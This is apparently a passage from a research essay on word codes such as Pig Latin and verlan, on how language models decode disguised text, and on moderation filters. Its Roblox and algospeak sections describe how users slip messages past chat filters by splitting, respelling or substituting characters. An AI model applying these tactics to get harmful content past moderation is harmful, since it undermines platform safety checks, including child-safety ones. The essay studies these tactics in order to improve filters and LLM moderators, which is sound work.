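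Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, removed whole words instead of letters. They replaced nouns, verbs and other content words with random nonsense, but kept common words such as "into" and endings such as "-ed". "A boy walked into a store to buy some gum" became "A throse clirsed into a ghoathe to glarn some scrill". Nothing in "scrill" leads back to "gum", so this is not a word code. The reader has two clues: the context, as with "apples" for "stairs" in rhyming slang, and the consistent meaning of each nonsense word throughout a passage. A harsher version removed the second clue by replacing every content word with "BLANK".

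In the main test, GPT-5.1 translated 150 passages from podcasts, screenplays and fiction back into ordinary English. Lupyan and Yang then measured how similar each translation was in meaning to the original, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average was 0.59, compared with 0.43 between the translation and a random passage of the same genre. The difference of 0.16 is a better guide to how much GPT-5.1 recovered than the 0.59 alone.

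Models scored about the same on average with the "BLANK" version, though the results varied more. Scores fell when Lupyan and Yang removed prepositions and auxiliary verbs, punctuation, or capitals and numerals. Reasoning models did the task well, models trained to follow instructions but not to reason did it badly, and models trained only to predict text could not do it at all.

Memory probably helped with some passages. The best score, 0.99, was for an excerpt from *Great Expectations*. Lupyan and Yang also compared nine published texts with unpublished student essays on the same topics. The published texts averaged 0.69 and the essays 0.61. The difference could be due to chance, but with only nine pairs, a real advantage for published texts could easily go undetected.

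Even an unpublished essay can be about something covered in a model's training data. In one essay about a film, a model translated "who sproles into an ghitch flount with his crurp" as "who moves into an apartment building with his wife", which is nearly right. It also gave the main character's name, Chow, which it couldn't have worked out from grammar alone, so it had probably recognised the film.

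Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, give examples from posts too new to have been in the training text. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly turned "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" into "88 receptions for 884 yards", a typical American football phrase, but it named the Giants and the Eagles instead of the Steelers and the Dolphins. OpenAI's o3 worked out that somebody was asking whether a food from a grocery shop was safe to eat, but took the food to be MSG. Given one restored word, "Netherlands", o3 translated the post correctly except that it mistook pork for beef.

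It therefore seems easier to recover the topic from context than the exact word. Most word codes give a reader more than context. For example, "tekram" still contains every letter of "market".

### Real languages in disguise

Other researchers have disguised whole languages, so that a model can't rely on having seen the result before. *Rashid* replaced the letters of ten languages, including French, Turkish and Hindi, according to an arbitrary table. A 26-letter alphabet allows only 25 shift ciphers but about 4 × 10²⁶ such tables, far too many to try one by one. When asked to identify and undo the disguise, GPT-5.1 consistently mistook French for English.

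GPT-5.1 could still understand a little without breaking the code. *Rashid* scored its English translations from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of characters they shared with a correct translation. With only the disguised text, GPT-5.1 scored 26, little more than chance. A word list, translated examples and notes on grammar raised the score to 42, compared with 61 for the undisguised languages. Even with this help, most of the translations were too poor to use. But *Rashid* presented the text as a newly discovered language and didn't test step-by-step reasoning, so a current reasoning model might do better.

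In *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025) tested whether GPT-4o-mini could learn disguised French and Latin from a grammar book. They avoided simpler disguises because earlier work suggested that models could read shift ciphers and scrambled letters. Their cipher replaced some letters with pairs of letters, so "cheval" ("horse") might become "jeugzorc". They also reversed the letter order in some French tests. Each of the 1,400 test items had its own cipher.

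Suppose the model has to translate "jeugzorvàt". The dictionary lists only "jeugzorc", meaning "horse". According to the grammar book, nouns ending in "-rc" usually change to "-rvàt" in the plural, the disguised form of the French change from "-al" to "-aux". The answer is therefore "horses".

All prompts included dictionary entries. Some also included translated examples from the grammar book, and others included full excerpts with both examples and explanations. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy when it wrote out its reasoning.

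| Help in the prompt | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary entries only | 2.4% | 0% |
| Dictionary and examples | 22.8% | 1.8% |
| Dictionary, examples and explanations | 32.4% | 9.5% |

The last two rows suggest that the explanations helped in addition to the examples they came with. But the model could apply only simple rules reliably. With the full excerpts, it translated every plural noun into English correctly, but only 4 per cent of phrases that also involved a difficult rule about French past participles. When the model wrote out its reasoning, its average for translation from English rose from 5.9 to 9.5 per cent, but its average for translation into English, which was 31.2 per cent without the reasoning, hardly changed.

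Marmonier and colleagues then trained GPT-4o-mini further on disguised French, with new ciphers and worked solutions. Its average score for translation into English nearly doubled, to 61.4 per cent, but its scores on disguised Latin fell from about 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. The model had become much better at applying French rules under a new cipher, but no better at learning unfamiliar grammar. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, so its low scores are weak evidence of what the strongest models can learn now.

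### Working out the rule from examples

Someone who hears a new word code usually has to work out the rule from examples. Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this skill in *LINGOLY-TOO* with 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. A typical puzzle gives phrases in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver uses them to translate new ones. A model that already knows the language could skip this work, so Khouja and colleagues also respelled each puzzle in up to six ways.

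In Turkish, the ending that means "without" is "-siz" after "e" or "i" and "-suz" after "o" or "u". Replacing the vowels at random would have hidden this pattern, so Khouja and colleagues chose new spellings that kept the vowel pairs together.

The best models answered about 59 per cent of the original questions correctly, but no model got more than 48 per cent of the respelled ones. GPT-5 had the top score. Some of the drop may come from the strange spelling rather than the loss of useful knowledge, since people also did 5.7 per cent worse on respelled versions of six fairly easy puzzles. But prior knowledge clearly helped. When Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to solve the puzzles, GPT-4o still answered 8 per cent of the original questions correctly, and 2 per cent of the respelled ones.

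Reasoning before answering also helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 44 per cent on the respelled puzzles with it and 30 per cent without. The ability varies widely between models. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported on a study by Gašper Beguš, Maksymilian Dąbkowski and Ryan Rhodes that tested, among other things, whether models could generalise the rules of a made-up language. Most models analysed language poorly, but one analysed it much as a graduate student in linguistics would.

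### Familiarity, context and reasoning

Models can read some codes they have never met, but they read familiar ones more easily. Familiarity mattered most for GPT-4, which had to answer at once and failed at a letter shift of two. A reasoning model can often work out an unfamiliar code by trying possible rules, if there are few enough to try and the result is recognisable. Context helps it choose between the results, and can suggest a meaning even when there is no rule to find.

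Most word codes should therefore be fairly easy for a current reasoning model, even if they are new to it. Reversing a word or swapping its syllables is among the first things to try, and speakers usually leave the rest of the sentence uncoded. The hardest words would be those that follow no rule. A model that had never encountered back slang could probably work out "tekram" by reading it backwards, but reversing "couter", the sellers' word for a sovereign, would not help. From "he paid a couter for the barrow", the model could infer that a couter was a sum of money, but not how much.

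## What players write when the Roblox chat filter blocks them

Players on Roblox, an online games platform popular with children, can choose any disguise they like to get past the chat filter, whereas researchers chose the code in most tests of language models. The players seem to prefer simpler disguises than Pig Latin. In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied what players wrote after the filter had replaced some of their words with hash signs. The researchers' main concern was child safety, so much of the chat they read was bullying, sexual talk or attempts to get personal details out of other players.

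### Recording the chat

Outsiders can't download Roblox chat, so Kaushik and colleagues recorded 336 hours of screen video in 2024 and 2025 on public servers of four popular games: Adopt Me!, Berry Avenue RP, Brookhaven RP and Royale High. Text-recognition software then extracted 2,040,839 chat messages from 105,214 users. The software recovered 92 per cent of the 10,731 messages that the researchers had typed out by hand to check it.

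The filter had masked at least part of 88,273 lines, about 4 per cent of the total. (The figures for the four games add up to 88,723, so two digits were probably swapped.) The software often misread a row of hash signs as "H"s or "4"s, so Kaushik and colleagues had to write rules to tell a masked word from a player typing "HAHAHA".

They then picked players with at least seven masked messages, taking some from each game, and read those players' messages together with the surrounding chat. They stopped after reading 12,612 messages from 94 users, when several batches in a row had added no new kind of response.

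The recordings contain only what the filter let through. When a player sent a masked line and then an ordinary one, the researchers had to judge from context whether the second was another attempt at the first or a change of subject.

### Six kinds of response

In the messages studied, players most often split a message into pieces and sent them on separate lines. Some reworded the message. Others kept the word but respelled it, for instance by dropping a letter or writing it as it sounds. Some used code words, mostly abbreviations that other players could work out from the rest of the conversation. Some replaced letters with similar-looking numbers or symbols, as in "m4rket". Others tried one version after another to see which would appear, occasionally complaining about the filter.

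These categories overlap. Kaushik and colleagues use the same exchange to illustrate both splitting and code words. Probing is a way to look for a disguise, not a disguise itself.

None of their examples is in Pig Latin, back slang or any other code that rearranges words by a rule. Number-for-letter spelling comes closest. A player who replaced every "a" with "4" would be using a reversible word code, but the players in the examples changed only a character or two in one word. The abbreviations are more like "couter", the street sellers' word for a sovereign, because no general rule can be used to recover the original.

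### Why small changes may be enough

Kaushik and colleagues did not interview the players, so any explanation of their choices is an inference. One obvious reason is speed. The 10,731 messages transcribed by hand came from two hours of video, or about 89 a minute. Dropping a letter takes no longer than typing the word normally, but the conversation might move on while a player was putting a sentence into Pig Latin.

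The players also had little chance to agree on a code. Roblox assigns them to public servers with whoever else is playing, up to 48 people at a time in the largest of the four games. A butcher and his assistant, by contrast, worked together every day. This is only a partial explanation, though, because many English-speaking children already know Pig Latin.

Roblox players usually wanted the people around them to understand their code words. All the ones Kaushik and colleagues found were insults, which only work if the target can read them. Costermongers and verlan speakers often wanted to exclude outsiders, but a Roblox player whose message has just been masked only needs to get it past the filter. A light disguise is better for that purpose because everybody else can still read it.

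The hash signs also showed players immediately that the filter had blocked something, and often which words, whereas a costermonger who called out "Cool the esclop" could not be sure whether the policeman had understood. If the next version appeared unmasked, it had worked. A player would sensibly start with a small change, stop as soon as one got through, and try something as laborious as Pig Latin only if easier disguises kept failing.

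Sometimes players hardly needed a disguise. The filter often masked one phrase and left the rest of the message, and Kaushik and colleagues found that other players could still tell what the sender meant. The hash signs may have helped by marking where a forbidden word belonged, as the dots in "b..ling" show where letters are missing.

Roblox has since changed how it filters swearing. According to Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026), the filter now replaces a rude phrase with a polite one, so an impatient player's message might appear as "Hurry up!" Other players no longer see a gap to fill in. The sender still sees what the filter blocked, so they still get feedback. The company also reports that the new filter is better at recognising letters replaced with numbers or symbols. The recordings predate these changes, and players may well have changed their habits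 since.

### What the language model was for

In a separate part of the audit, Kaushik and colleagues used a language model to find unsafe messages that the filter had missed. They divided the chat into 38,856 conversations of 50 lines each, since a remark that looks harmless alone may be harmful in context. To choose a model, they labelled 2,000 conversations themselves. They excluded 33 that were not in English and judged 287 of the rest unsafe and 1,680 safe.

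They compared four models that they could run on their own computers, so as not to send children's messages to an outside company. They chose gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, because it had the highest F1 score. This score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that really are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe conversations that the model flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

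gpt-oss-120b had a precision of 32 per cent and a recall of 71 per cent, giving it an F1 score of 44 per cent.

| Researchers' label | Flagged by gpt-oss-120b | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (287) | 205 | 82 |
| Safe (1,680) | 437 | 1,243 |

Its accuracy, the share of all conversations it labelled correctly, was 74 per cent. A program that called every conversation safe would have scored 85 per cent.

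According to the text of the audit, gpt-oss-120b labelled 7,254 conversations in the full collection "absolutely unsafe", but a table of its labels gives 5,208. Kaushik and colleagues reviewed 440 flagged conversations and agreed with the model on 322 of them, or 73 per cent. The rate in the trial was 32 per cent, probably because they had counted any label other than "absolutely safe" as a flag, even "possibly safe". In the full search, they counted only "absolutely unsafe".

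The stricter standard must also have excluded some unsafe conversations that the looser one would have caught. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that the model missed more than a quarter of the unsafe conversations in the trial, and they treat their results as a lower bound on the amount of unsafe chat. The model probably missed a larger share in the full search. But they also instructed it to count mild swearing and talk about being gay as definitely unsafe, so the total of 7,254 conversations does not measure serious harm.

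These errors barely affect the six kinds of response, because the researchers found the masked lines by searching for hash signs and then read the messages themselves. Reading them by hand matters especially for word codes, because the model was also instructed to treat garbled or non-English text as safe, since the text-recognition software produced a lot of garbage. A model following that instruction might have dismissed "arketmay" as a recognition error, while a person reading a player's messages in order would be more likely to notice that it was Pig Latin.

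### Could the audit have missed Pig Latin?

The main reason for caution is how the players were chosen. The close reading included only players with at least seven masked messages, so it overrepresents people whose disguises failed or who started without one. A player who used Pig Latin from the start, and whose messages always got through, would not have been chosen.

The group was also small. If one in every 100 frequently masked players used Pig Latin, the chance that a random sample of 94 would include none of them is 0.99⁹⁴, or about 39 per cent. If one in 30 used it, the chance would fall to about 4 per cent. The 94 players were not a random sample, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that Pig Latin was uncommon among such players rather than absent.

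Kaushik and colleagues probably also lost some of the smaller disguises when they removed repeated text by deleting lines more than 85 per cent similar to another line. "See you at the market" has 21 characters, counting spaces. If a player sent it again with one letter changed, 20 of the 21 would match, and the software could treat the new line as a duplicate. "Arketmay" is different enough from "market" to be kept. The audit may therefore have underestimated how often players respelled a single word, but this step doesn't explain the lack of Pig Latin.

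The type of filter the players faced is harder to determine, because Roblox does not publish its full workings and the recordings show only the results. Roblox (2025) describes a system that began with rules more than a decade ago and added a transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, in about 2020. By 2025 it used many specialised models to check an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day. Kaushik and colleagues noticed that the filter sometimes masked a whole phrase rather than a single word, which suggests that it did more than look words up in a list.

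When a player's respelled word got through, it may have been missing from a keyword list, or a model may have read it correctly and classified the message as acceptable. A success therefore doesn't necessarily mean the player evaded a keyword filter. Roblox also trains its models on new slang and on messages that users report, so a disguise that works one month may fail the next.

Kaushik and colleagues conclude that players will respond to any improvement in moderation with new tactics. This is plausible, since players in the audit often tried again after the filter masked a message. But the researchers did not compare the same players before and after a change to the filter. They also reconnected to the servers every hour, so they may have seen many players only briefly, and their evidence covers players' next few messages rather than their behavior over months.

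### Word codes on other platforms

TikTok users get less help from the filter. *Among the New Words*, a column in the journal American Speech, noted in 2024 that they have no public list of forbidden words. They avoid words they suspect will cause trouble, along with related ones. The result is algospeak, from "algorithm" and "speak". Lorenz (2022), in *Internet ‘algospeak’ is changing our language in real time*, applies the term to the code words and phrases people use to keep their posts from being removed or shown to fewer viewers.

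People choose some of these words mainly for their rhythm, such as "panini" for "pandemic". A viewer has to learn or guess each one, as with Cockney rhyming slang. In *They edited out her nip nops*, Calhoun and Fawcett (2023) found that TikTok users also changed sounds, spellings and the structure of words, much as people do in other language games. Users have also started doing this for jokes and social commentary in posts that run little risk of removal.

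One TikTok phrase comes close to a word code. PBA's *Is Social Media Censorship Unaliving Language*, a public-television video, explains that some creators believe TikTok suppresses links to other platforms, so they say "blink in lio" instead of "link in bio", which refers to the link on their profile page. Swapping the opening consonants of "link" and "bio", as Boubée did within single words, would give "bink in lio", but the creators also keep the "l", which produces the ordinary word "blink". As with "appleway", only a substring filter would catch it.

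Spanish posts about Covid-19 provide a clearer example. Romero-Vicente (2021), a researcher at the disinformation research group EU DisinfoLab, collected posts whose writers had disguised words such as "vacuna" ("vaccine"). One Twitter user reversed the syllables "va", "cu" and "na" and added the plural "s" to write "nacuvas". French verlan also reorders syllables, but its speakers would normally cut a word of this length only once, which would give "cunava" or "navacu".

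"Nacuva" was an exception even there. Most of the disguised words that Romero-Vicente reproduces replace letters with numbers or similar-sounding consonants, or add punctuation in the middle, like the respellings on Roblox. She set out to collect telling examples rather than count them, so we can't tell from her selection how common each method was. She also thought the disguises strengthened a sense of belonging among people who saw themselves as opposing censorship by technology companies. If so, a disguise could be worth using even when it didn't fool the filter.

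Evidence of people using Pig Latin or French verlan against a filter is harder to find. The OQLF's dictionary entry for *trompe-algorithme*, the French equivalent of algospeak, lists altered spellings, emojis, metaphors and euphemisms. It does not list verlan, though it makes clear that there are other methods. French speakers may also use verlan online without thinking about a filter. "Meuf", verlan for "femme", is an everyday word, so a post containing it would not show whether the writer was avoiding "femme" or writing as they speak.

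## Adding Pig Latin and verlan to a keyword filter

Suppose a web forum's keyword filter lists 1,000 words, 200 of which begin with a vowel, and the forum's owner notices "arketmay" in a few posts. The simplest response is to add the Pig Latin form of every listed word.

### A longer list

The 800 words that begin with a consonant have one Pig Latin form each, which adds 800 entries. (A few words, such as "hour" with its silent "h", would need an extra form or two.) The other 200 can each take any of the four common endings, which adds another 800. The full list of 2,600 entries would still fit within Discord's limit of 3,000 keywords.

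A substring filter needs only the first 800, because it already finds "apple" inside "appleway". Its entry for "market" also catches "markets", but an entry for "arketmay" misses "arketsmay" because the plural "s" ends up in the middle. The owner would have to add the Pig Latin plurals separately.

The list grows much faster if users change the ending. Boar Etruscan, with its "-uv" ending, would take another 1,000 entries. Suppose the ending can be any syllable with one vowel letter and at most one consonant on each side. There are 21 consonants, or none, before the vowel, five vowels, and 21 consonants, or none, after it:

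22 × 5 × 22 = 2,420 endings

For 1,000 words, that makes up to 2,420,000 entries.

The owner could instead list only the part that stays the same. In a filter where an asterisk stands for any letters, "arketm\*" covers "arketmay", "arketmuv" and the rest. This works for long words but not for short ones. "Tea" becomes "eatay" in Pig Latin, so the entry would be "eat\*", which would also block "eat", "eaten" and "eating".

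### Decoding before matching

A filter can also decode Pig Latin and check the result against the original 1,000 words. The number of consonants that moved isn't clear from the coded word, so the filter tries moving back one and then two. For "arketmay" this gives "market" and "tmarke", and "market" is on the list. The filter also has to try removing "-way", "-yay" and "-hay" in case the original word began with a vowel. It can skip words that begin with a consonant, such as "Monday" and "birthday", because Pig Latin words nearly always begin with a vowel.

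Decoding takes a few extra comparisons per word and keeps the list short, but unknown endings can still cause false matches. If the filter may remove any syllable, it can take "-ing" off "eating", move the "t" to the front and find "tea".

Even with the usual endings, some ordinary English words happen to be Pig Latin for others.

| Word in the text | Decoded as Pig Latin |
|---|---|
| ashtray | trash |
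| outlay | lout |
| overlay | lover |
| underplay | plunder |

"Ashtray" is Pig Latin for "trash", so if "trash" is on the list, a decoding filter will block every mention of an ashtray. A filter with a longer list will too, since "ashtray" is one of the 1,600 new entries. The owner could exempt all words in an English dictionary, but then "ashtray" would get through even when somebody meant "trash".

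A reader can usually tell from context whether "ashtray" is the ordinary word or Pig Latin for "trash". It has its ordinary meaning in "he stubbed out his cigarette in the ashtray", but is probably Pig Latin in "the bin lorry comes tomorrow, so put out the ashtray tonight".

Exempting dictionary words doesn't help with "earway", which isn't an English word. Like "inkway", it has two possible originals, "ear" and "wear". If only "wear" is on the list, the filter must either block both words or let both through. A reader can tell which word is meant in "my earway hurts" and "what should I earway to the party?", but the filter can't, because it compares one word at a time. The owner could list whole phrases, such as "my earway hurts", but there are too many to list them all.

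### The Scunthorpe problem

Keyword filters blocked harmless words long before anyone tried to make them decode word codes. In 1996 AOL, then a major internet provider, refused to let residents of Scunthorpe, an English town, open accounts because the town's name contains an obscenity. According to The New Daily (2018), AOL got the name past its own filter by changing it to "Sconthorpe" on its computers.

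Programmers now call it the "Scunthorpe problem" when a filter blocks harmless text because of a string inside it. The case quickly became a standard warning. A contributor to a June 1996 issue of the RISKS Digest, a bulletin about computer hazards, cited it while complaining about "dumb string searches".

Decoding can make a filter block more harmless words, because the filter has more strings to search. A substring filter for "cat" already blocks "locate". If it also reversed each word to catch back slang, it would find "cat" in "contact", "attack" and "tactic". Matching whole words would avoid these errors, but a filter that listed "saw" would still block "was".

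### Verlan needs a dictionary

Verlan has no fixed ending like Pig Latin's "-ay", so a filter has to test every word by splitting it between syllables and swapping the parts. This turns "tromé" into "métro", but it turns "céfran" into "francé", which the filter can match to "français" only by comparing sounds. Comparing sounds also helps with variant spellings, such as "kébar" and "quebar".

But more words sound alike than look alike. "Béton", as in Renaud's song "Laisse béton", is verlan for "tomber" ("fall" or "drop"), but it is also the French for "concrete". A filter that compares spellings turns it into "tonbé" and finds no match. One that compares sounds finds "tomber" and, if that word is listed, also blocks posts about concrete. In 2008, the free wireless service in Whakatāne, New Zealand, blocked searches for the town's name because its filter compared sounds, and "wh" in Māori usually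 sounds like "f". The town had to add its name to a list of exceptions.

Neither method recovers "femme" from "meuf", because speakers dropped the original vowel when they shortened the word. The filter needs a dictionary entry that pairs the two words, and similar entries for "keum", "tieks" and other irregular forms.

A filter that lists "méchant" ("nasty") and correctly pairs it with "chanmé" could still block "chanmé" when somebody means it as praise. It is also unclear which words need converting, since "meuf" is itself in French dictionaries. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey of research on irregular spelling, points out that there is no agreed definition of normalised text. Even "labor" and "labour" have no single standard form. Normalisation can also remove useful traces of dialect.

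A filter's verlan dictionary would resemble outsiders' glossaries of earlier argots, such as Hotten's of back slang and Larchey's of largonji. A glossary can include words that no rule would decode, such as "couter" for a sovereign, but somebody has to hear a word before listing it. By the time "géman" ("eat") was in the dictionary, speakers might have moved on to "gemgem".

A person who had learned from a glossary that "cool" could mean "look" would still understand "a cool evening", but a filter with "cool" on its list would block the phrase. The filter can, however, look up every word instantly, which nobody could do while listening to two costermongers talking at full speed.

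Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Phonemizing User-Generated Text*, measured how much a modern glossary covers. They collected informal spellings such as "pls" and "idk" from annotated social media posts to help text-to-speech software pronounce them. Their English list of 1,413 forms covered 70.9 per cent of the informal words in a separate set of sentences. Their longer Korean list, with 1,607 forms, covered only 25.3 per cent. Some listed forms were also ambiguous, such as "ig", which can mean "I guess" or "Instagram".

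To extend the lists, they asked a language model for more informal spellings and discarded any that were already standard words in their data, the same precaution as exempting "ashtray".

### What normalisation gains and costs

Most recent measurements of normalisation concern simpler disguises, including the kind of respelling that Roblox players used. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested normalisation with a Polish classifier that sorts text into five categories of harm. They disguised 520 prompts in six ways, for example by adding spaces, repeating letters or replacing letters with numbers. This lowered the classifier's F1 score, averaged over the categories, from 0.496 to 0.405. When a program undid most of the disguises first, the score rose to 0.473, recovering about three quarters of the loss.

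The test favoured normalisation because Górski and colleagues were undoing disguises they had applied themselves. All the prompts were harmful, so the test could not measure how often normalisation would cause false positives.

Ma, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured such false matches in *Breaking the Cloak!*. Chinese internet users often disguise an insult by replacing its characters with others that sound similar. Ma and colleagues built a program that looked for any string of characters that sounded like a listed insult, ignoring tone and allowing for regional accents. It wrongly matched "gānjìng" ("clean") to "gàngjīng" ("troll"), much as a Pig Latin decoder would match "ashtray" to "trash".

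They then added a language model to check the context. The program kept a match only if the model gave the sentence a higher probability with the insult restored than as written. The table shows the results per 10,000 characters in one of their two collections.

| Result per 10,000 characters | Matching alone | Matching and context check |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised characters found | 241 | 179 |
| Disguised characters missed | 19 | 80 |
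| Harmless characters flagged | 1,874 | 18 |

Matching alone found 93 per cent of the disguised characters, but only 11 per cent of the characters it flagged were disguised. Adding the context check lowered the share found to 69 per cent but raised the share of correct flags to 91 per cent. With matching alone, the share of correct flags varied greatly with the text, and in the other collection it was 86 per cent.

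Normalisation seems to matter less for ordinary informal writing. Jeon and colleagues ran an OpenAI moderation model on 18,373 sentences, first as people had written them and then in standard spelling. The share it flagged rose from 7.02 to 7.63 per cent, an increase of 111 sentences. But the outcome changed for 385, so the model must have flagged 248 new sentences and cleared 137 it had flagged before. They don't say how many of these changes were improvements.

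Undoing more substitutions does not necessarily give better results. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested nine detectors of AI-written text on documents in which some letters had been replaced with lookalikes from other alphabets. A full table of lookalikes from Unicode, the standard for encoding characters, removed 98.0 per cent of the substitutes, compared with 61.8 per cent for a shorter, selected table. But the full table made four of the detectors misclassify more human writing as AI-written, while the shorter one caused no such increase.

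False positives also matter more when disguised words are rare, because they then make up a larger share of any filter's flags. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial safety service on invented messages, about half of them harmful. In English, it flagged 92.5 per cent of manipulative messages, such as attempts to trick people into giving away codes, and 4.3 per cent of harmless ones, so about 96 per cent of its flags were correct. If only 100 of every 10,000 messages were harmful, the service would flag about 93 harmful messages and 426 harmless ones at the same rates, and only 18 per cent of its flags would be correct. It might do better on everyday chat, because Tuzhykov deliberately made the harmless messages difficult.

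Pig Latin appears to be rare in online chat, so nearly everyone who types "ashtray" means an ashtray, and a filter that decoded the word to "trash" would almost always be wrong. "Arketmay" has no ordinary meaning, so blocking it would seldom be a mistake. The best compromise for Pig Latin is therefore probably to decode only words that aren't in a dictionary. The filter would miss the occasional disguised "trash", and "earway" could still mean either "ear" or "wear". Verlan would need a much larger list of exceptions and somebody to keep its dictionary up to date.

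Another option is to train a classifier on disguised text instead of restoring the original spelling. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, disguised Korean sentences by several rules, including one that reorders syllables, as verlan does. A classifier trained only on plain sentences had an F1 score of 54 per cent on the disguised ones. Training it on disguised sentences instead raised that score to 90 per cent and slightly improved its performance on plain text. The training and test sentences were disguised by the same rules, so the classifier might do worse on a new disguise.

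Restoring the original wording was harder. GPT-4.1 scored 53 out of 100 for how closely its restored text matched the original after seeing five examples, while three Korean speakers averaged 82 on a sample of 500 sentences. A classifier can skip this step because it only has to decide whether a message is harmful.

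## Language models as moderators of disguised text

A language model that can read "arketmay" can moderate the message without first turning the word back into "market". Its developers or the platform give it a policy in ordinary language, which it applies to each message. According to Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, platforms are turning to such moderators as Perspective API, a widely used service that scores comments for toxicity, shuts down.

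A moderator has to notice that a word is disguised, recover its meaning and judge whether the message breaks the rules. Suppose a forum about detective novels bans spoilers and somebody posts "the utlerbay did it", with "butler" in Pig Latin. A model might mistake "utlerbay" for a character's surname. It might notice the disguise but recover the wrong word. Or it might recover "butler" but misjudge the message, because the writer was joking about detective stories in general. A model can also make the right decision without recovering the word, since "the … did it" is suspicious enough in a thread about a new novel.

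### Chinese posts with altered characters

Many Chinese characters combine simpler ones. The character for "add", for example, combines those for "strength" and "mouth". Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) disguised characters in *SinoGlyphBench* by writing such parts separately or by replacing them with similar-looking symbols from other scripts, much as an English writer might type "vv" for "w". They changed only how the words looked, although some of the original posts already contained words respelled by sound.

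Researchers took 980 posts from three existing collections and sorted them into attacks on a social group, other abuse, harmless posts, and posts too unclear to label. They then disguised the words that mattered most for the classification, the words around them, or both. Two annotators who saw the altered characters one at a time, without a surrounding sentence, identified 99 per cent correctly.

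Twelve models from six developers, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled the posts. All twelve received the posts as text, and ten also received them as pictures of text. This produced 176,916 pairs of decisions, each with one decision on a disguised post and one on its original.

| Type of post | Correct label on original | Correct label on disguised version |
|---|---|---|
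| Attack on a group | 51% | 46% |
| Other abuse | 30% | 26% |
| Harmless | 89% | 78% |
| Too unclear to label | 6% | 10% |
| All posts | 50% | 45% |

When the posts were disguised, the share of harmful posts that the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of harmless posts that they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7 points.

Accuracy fell from 50 to 45 per cent when the posts were disguised, but more decisions changed than that drop suggests. Out of every 100 original posts, the models labelled about 50 correctly. In disguise, they got about 12 of those wrong and 7 others right, perhaps often by luck. Overall, they kept 75.7 per cent of their correct decisions. They kept only 82 per cent even when the key words were in plain view and only the surrounding words were disguised.

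The scores on the original posts are low partly because the labels are hard to apply. A model that recognised an attack on a group as abuse still got no credit if it chose the wrong one of the two harmful labels. The two people who annotated each post also had difficulty, scoring 0.33 before resolving their disagreements, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

The models also varied greatly. On a smaller set of 157 posts, with both the key words and the surrounding text disguised, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept about 95 per cent of its correct decisions on text, while Intern-S1-Pro kept about 48 per cent. The average is therefore a poor guide to what a strong model can do, and the best models of late 2026 probably lose little accuracy when text is disguised this way.

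Wang and colleagues also tested whether warning the models that a post might be in disguise helped. On the same 157 posts, models given the warning kept an average of about 81 per cent of their correct decisions, just over one percentage point more than without it, for both text and pictures. GPT-5.5 gained more on the most heavily disguised text, rising from 75 to 81 per cent. Using pictures instead of text helped in some cases and hurt in others. The warning would probably have helped more if the models' main problem had been failing to detect the disguise.

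### Which step went wrong

Each answer had to include a copy of the visible text, the model's interpretation of the writer's intended message, and a label. Wang and colleagues checked these in that order against the correct versions and recorded the first mismatch.

| First mismatch | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Copy of the visible text | 24.8% |
| Recovered message | 12.0% |
| Label | 32.8% |
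| None | 30.4% |
| Unusable answer | 0.1% |

The model chose the correct label in 45 per cent of answers, but only 30 per cent of answers had no mismatch. In about 15 per cent of all answers, it chose the correct label despite copying or recovering the text badly. These shares depend on how closely the text has to match. Copying errors ranged from 17 per cent under Wang and colleagues' loosest standard to 34 per cent under their strictest.

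Even when a model copied and recovered the text well enough to pass the test, it chose the wrong label about half the time. The models also mislabelled about half of the original posts, so the disguise probably didn't cause most of these errors. Some may still be reading errors, because a recovered message could pass the test even if the one important word was wrong.

*SinoGlyphBench* does not separately score whether a model notices that text is disguised. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, scored this separately, using restaurant and other reviews on Google Maps. Some Chinese-speaking customers write complaints in code so that other Chinese speakers get the warning but the owner, who may rely on machine translation, does not. Butchers did the reverse, using code to keep customers from understanding. One reviewer wrote "newspaper eat", the literal English translation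 of "bào chī", which sounds like "bù hǎo chī" ("not tasty") spoken quickly.

Of the 7,744 reviews in the collection, 900 contained a code. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 92 per cent of these, but a third of the reviews it flagged contained no code. Codes are much rarer in everyday use. Wan and colleagues found only 19 among 5,391 restaurant reviews, so a model with the same false alarm rate would probably flag many more uncoded reviews than coded ones.

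They then asked models to guess how many stars each reviewer had given, which tests judgment. The table gives the average squared error, so a guess two stars off counts four times as much as a guess one star off.

| Model | Reviews without a code | Coded reviews | Coded reviews, decoded first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Decoding the reviews removed most of GPT-5-mini's extra error but none of DeepSeek's, even though DeepSeek had the best overall score for noticing codes. The coded reviews may have been harder to rate even in plain language.

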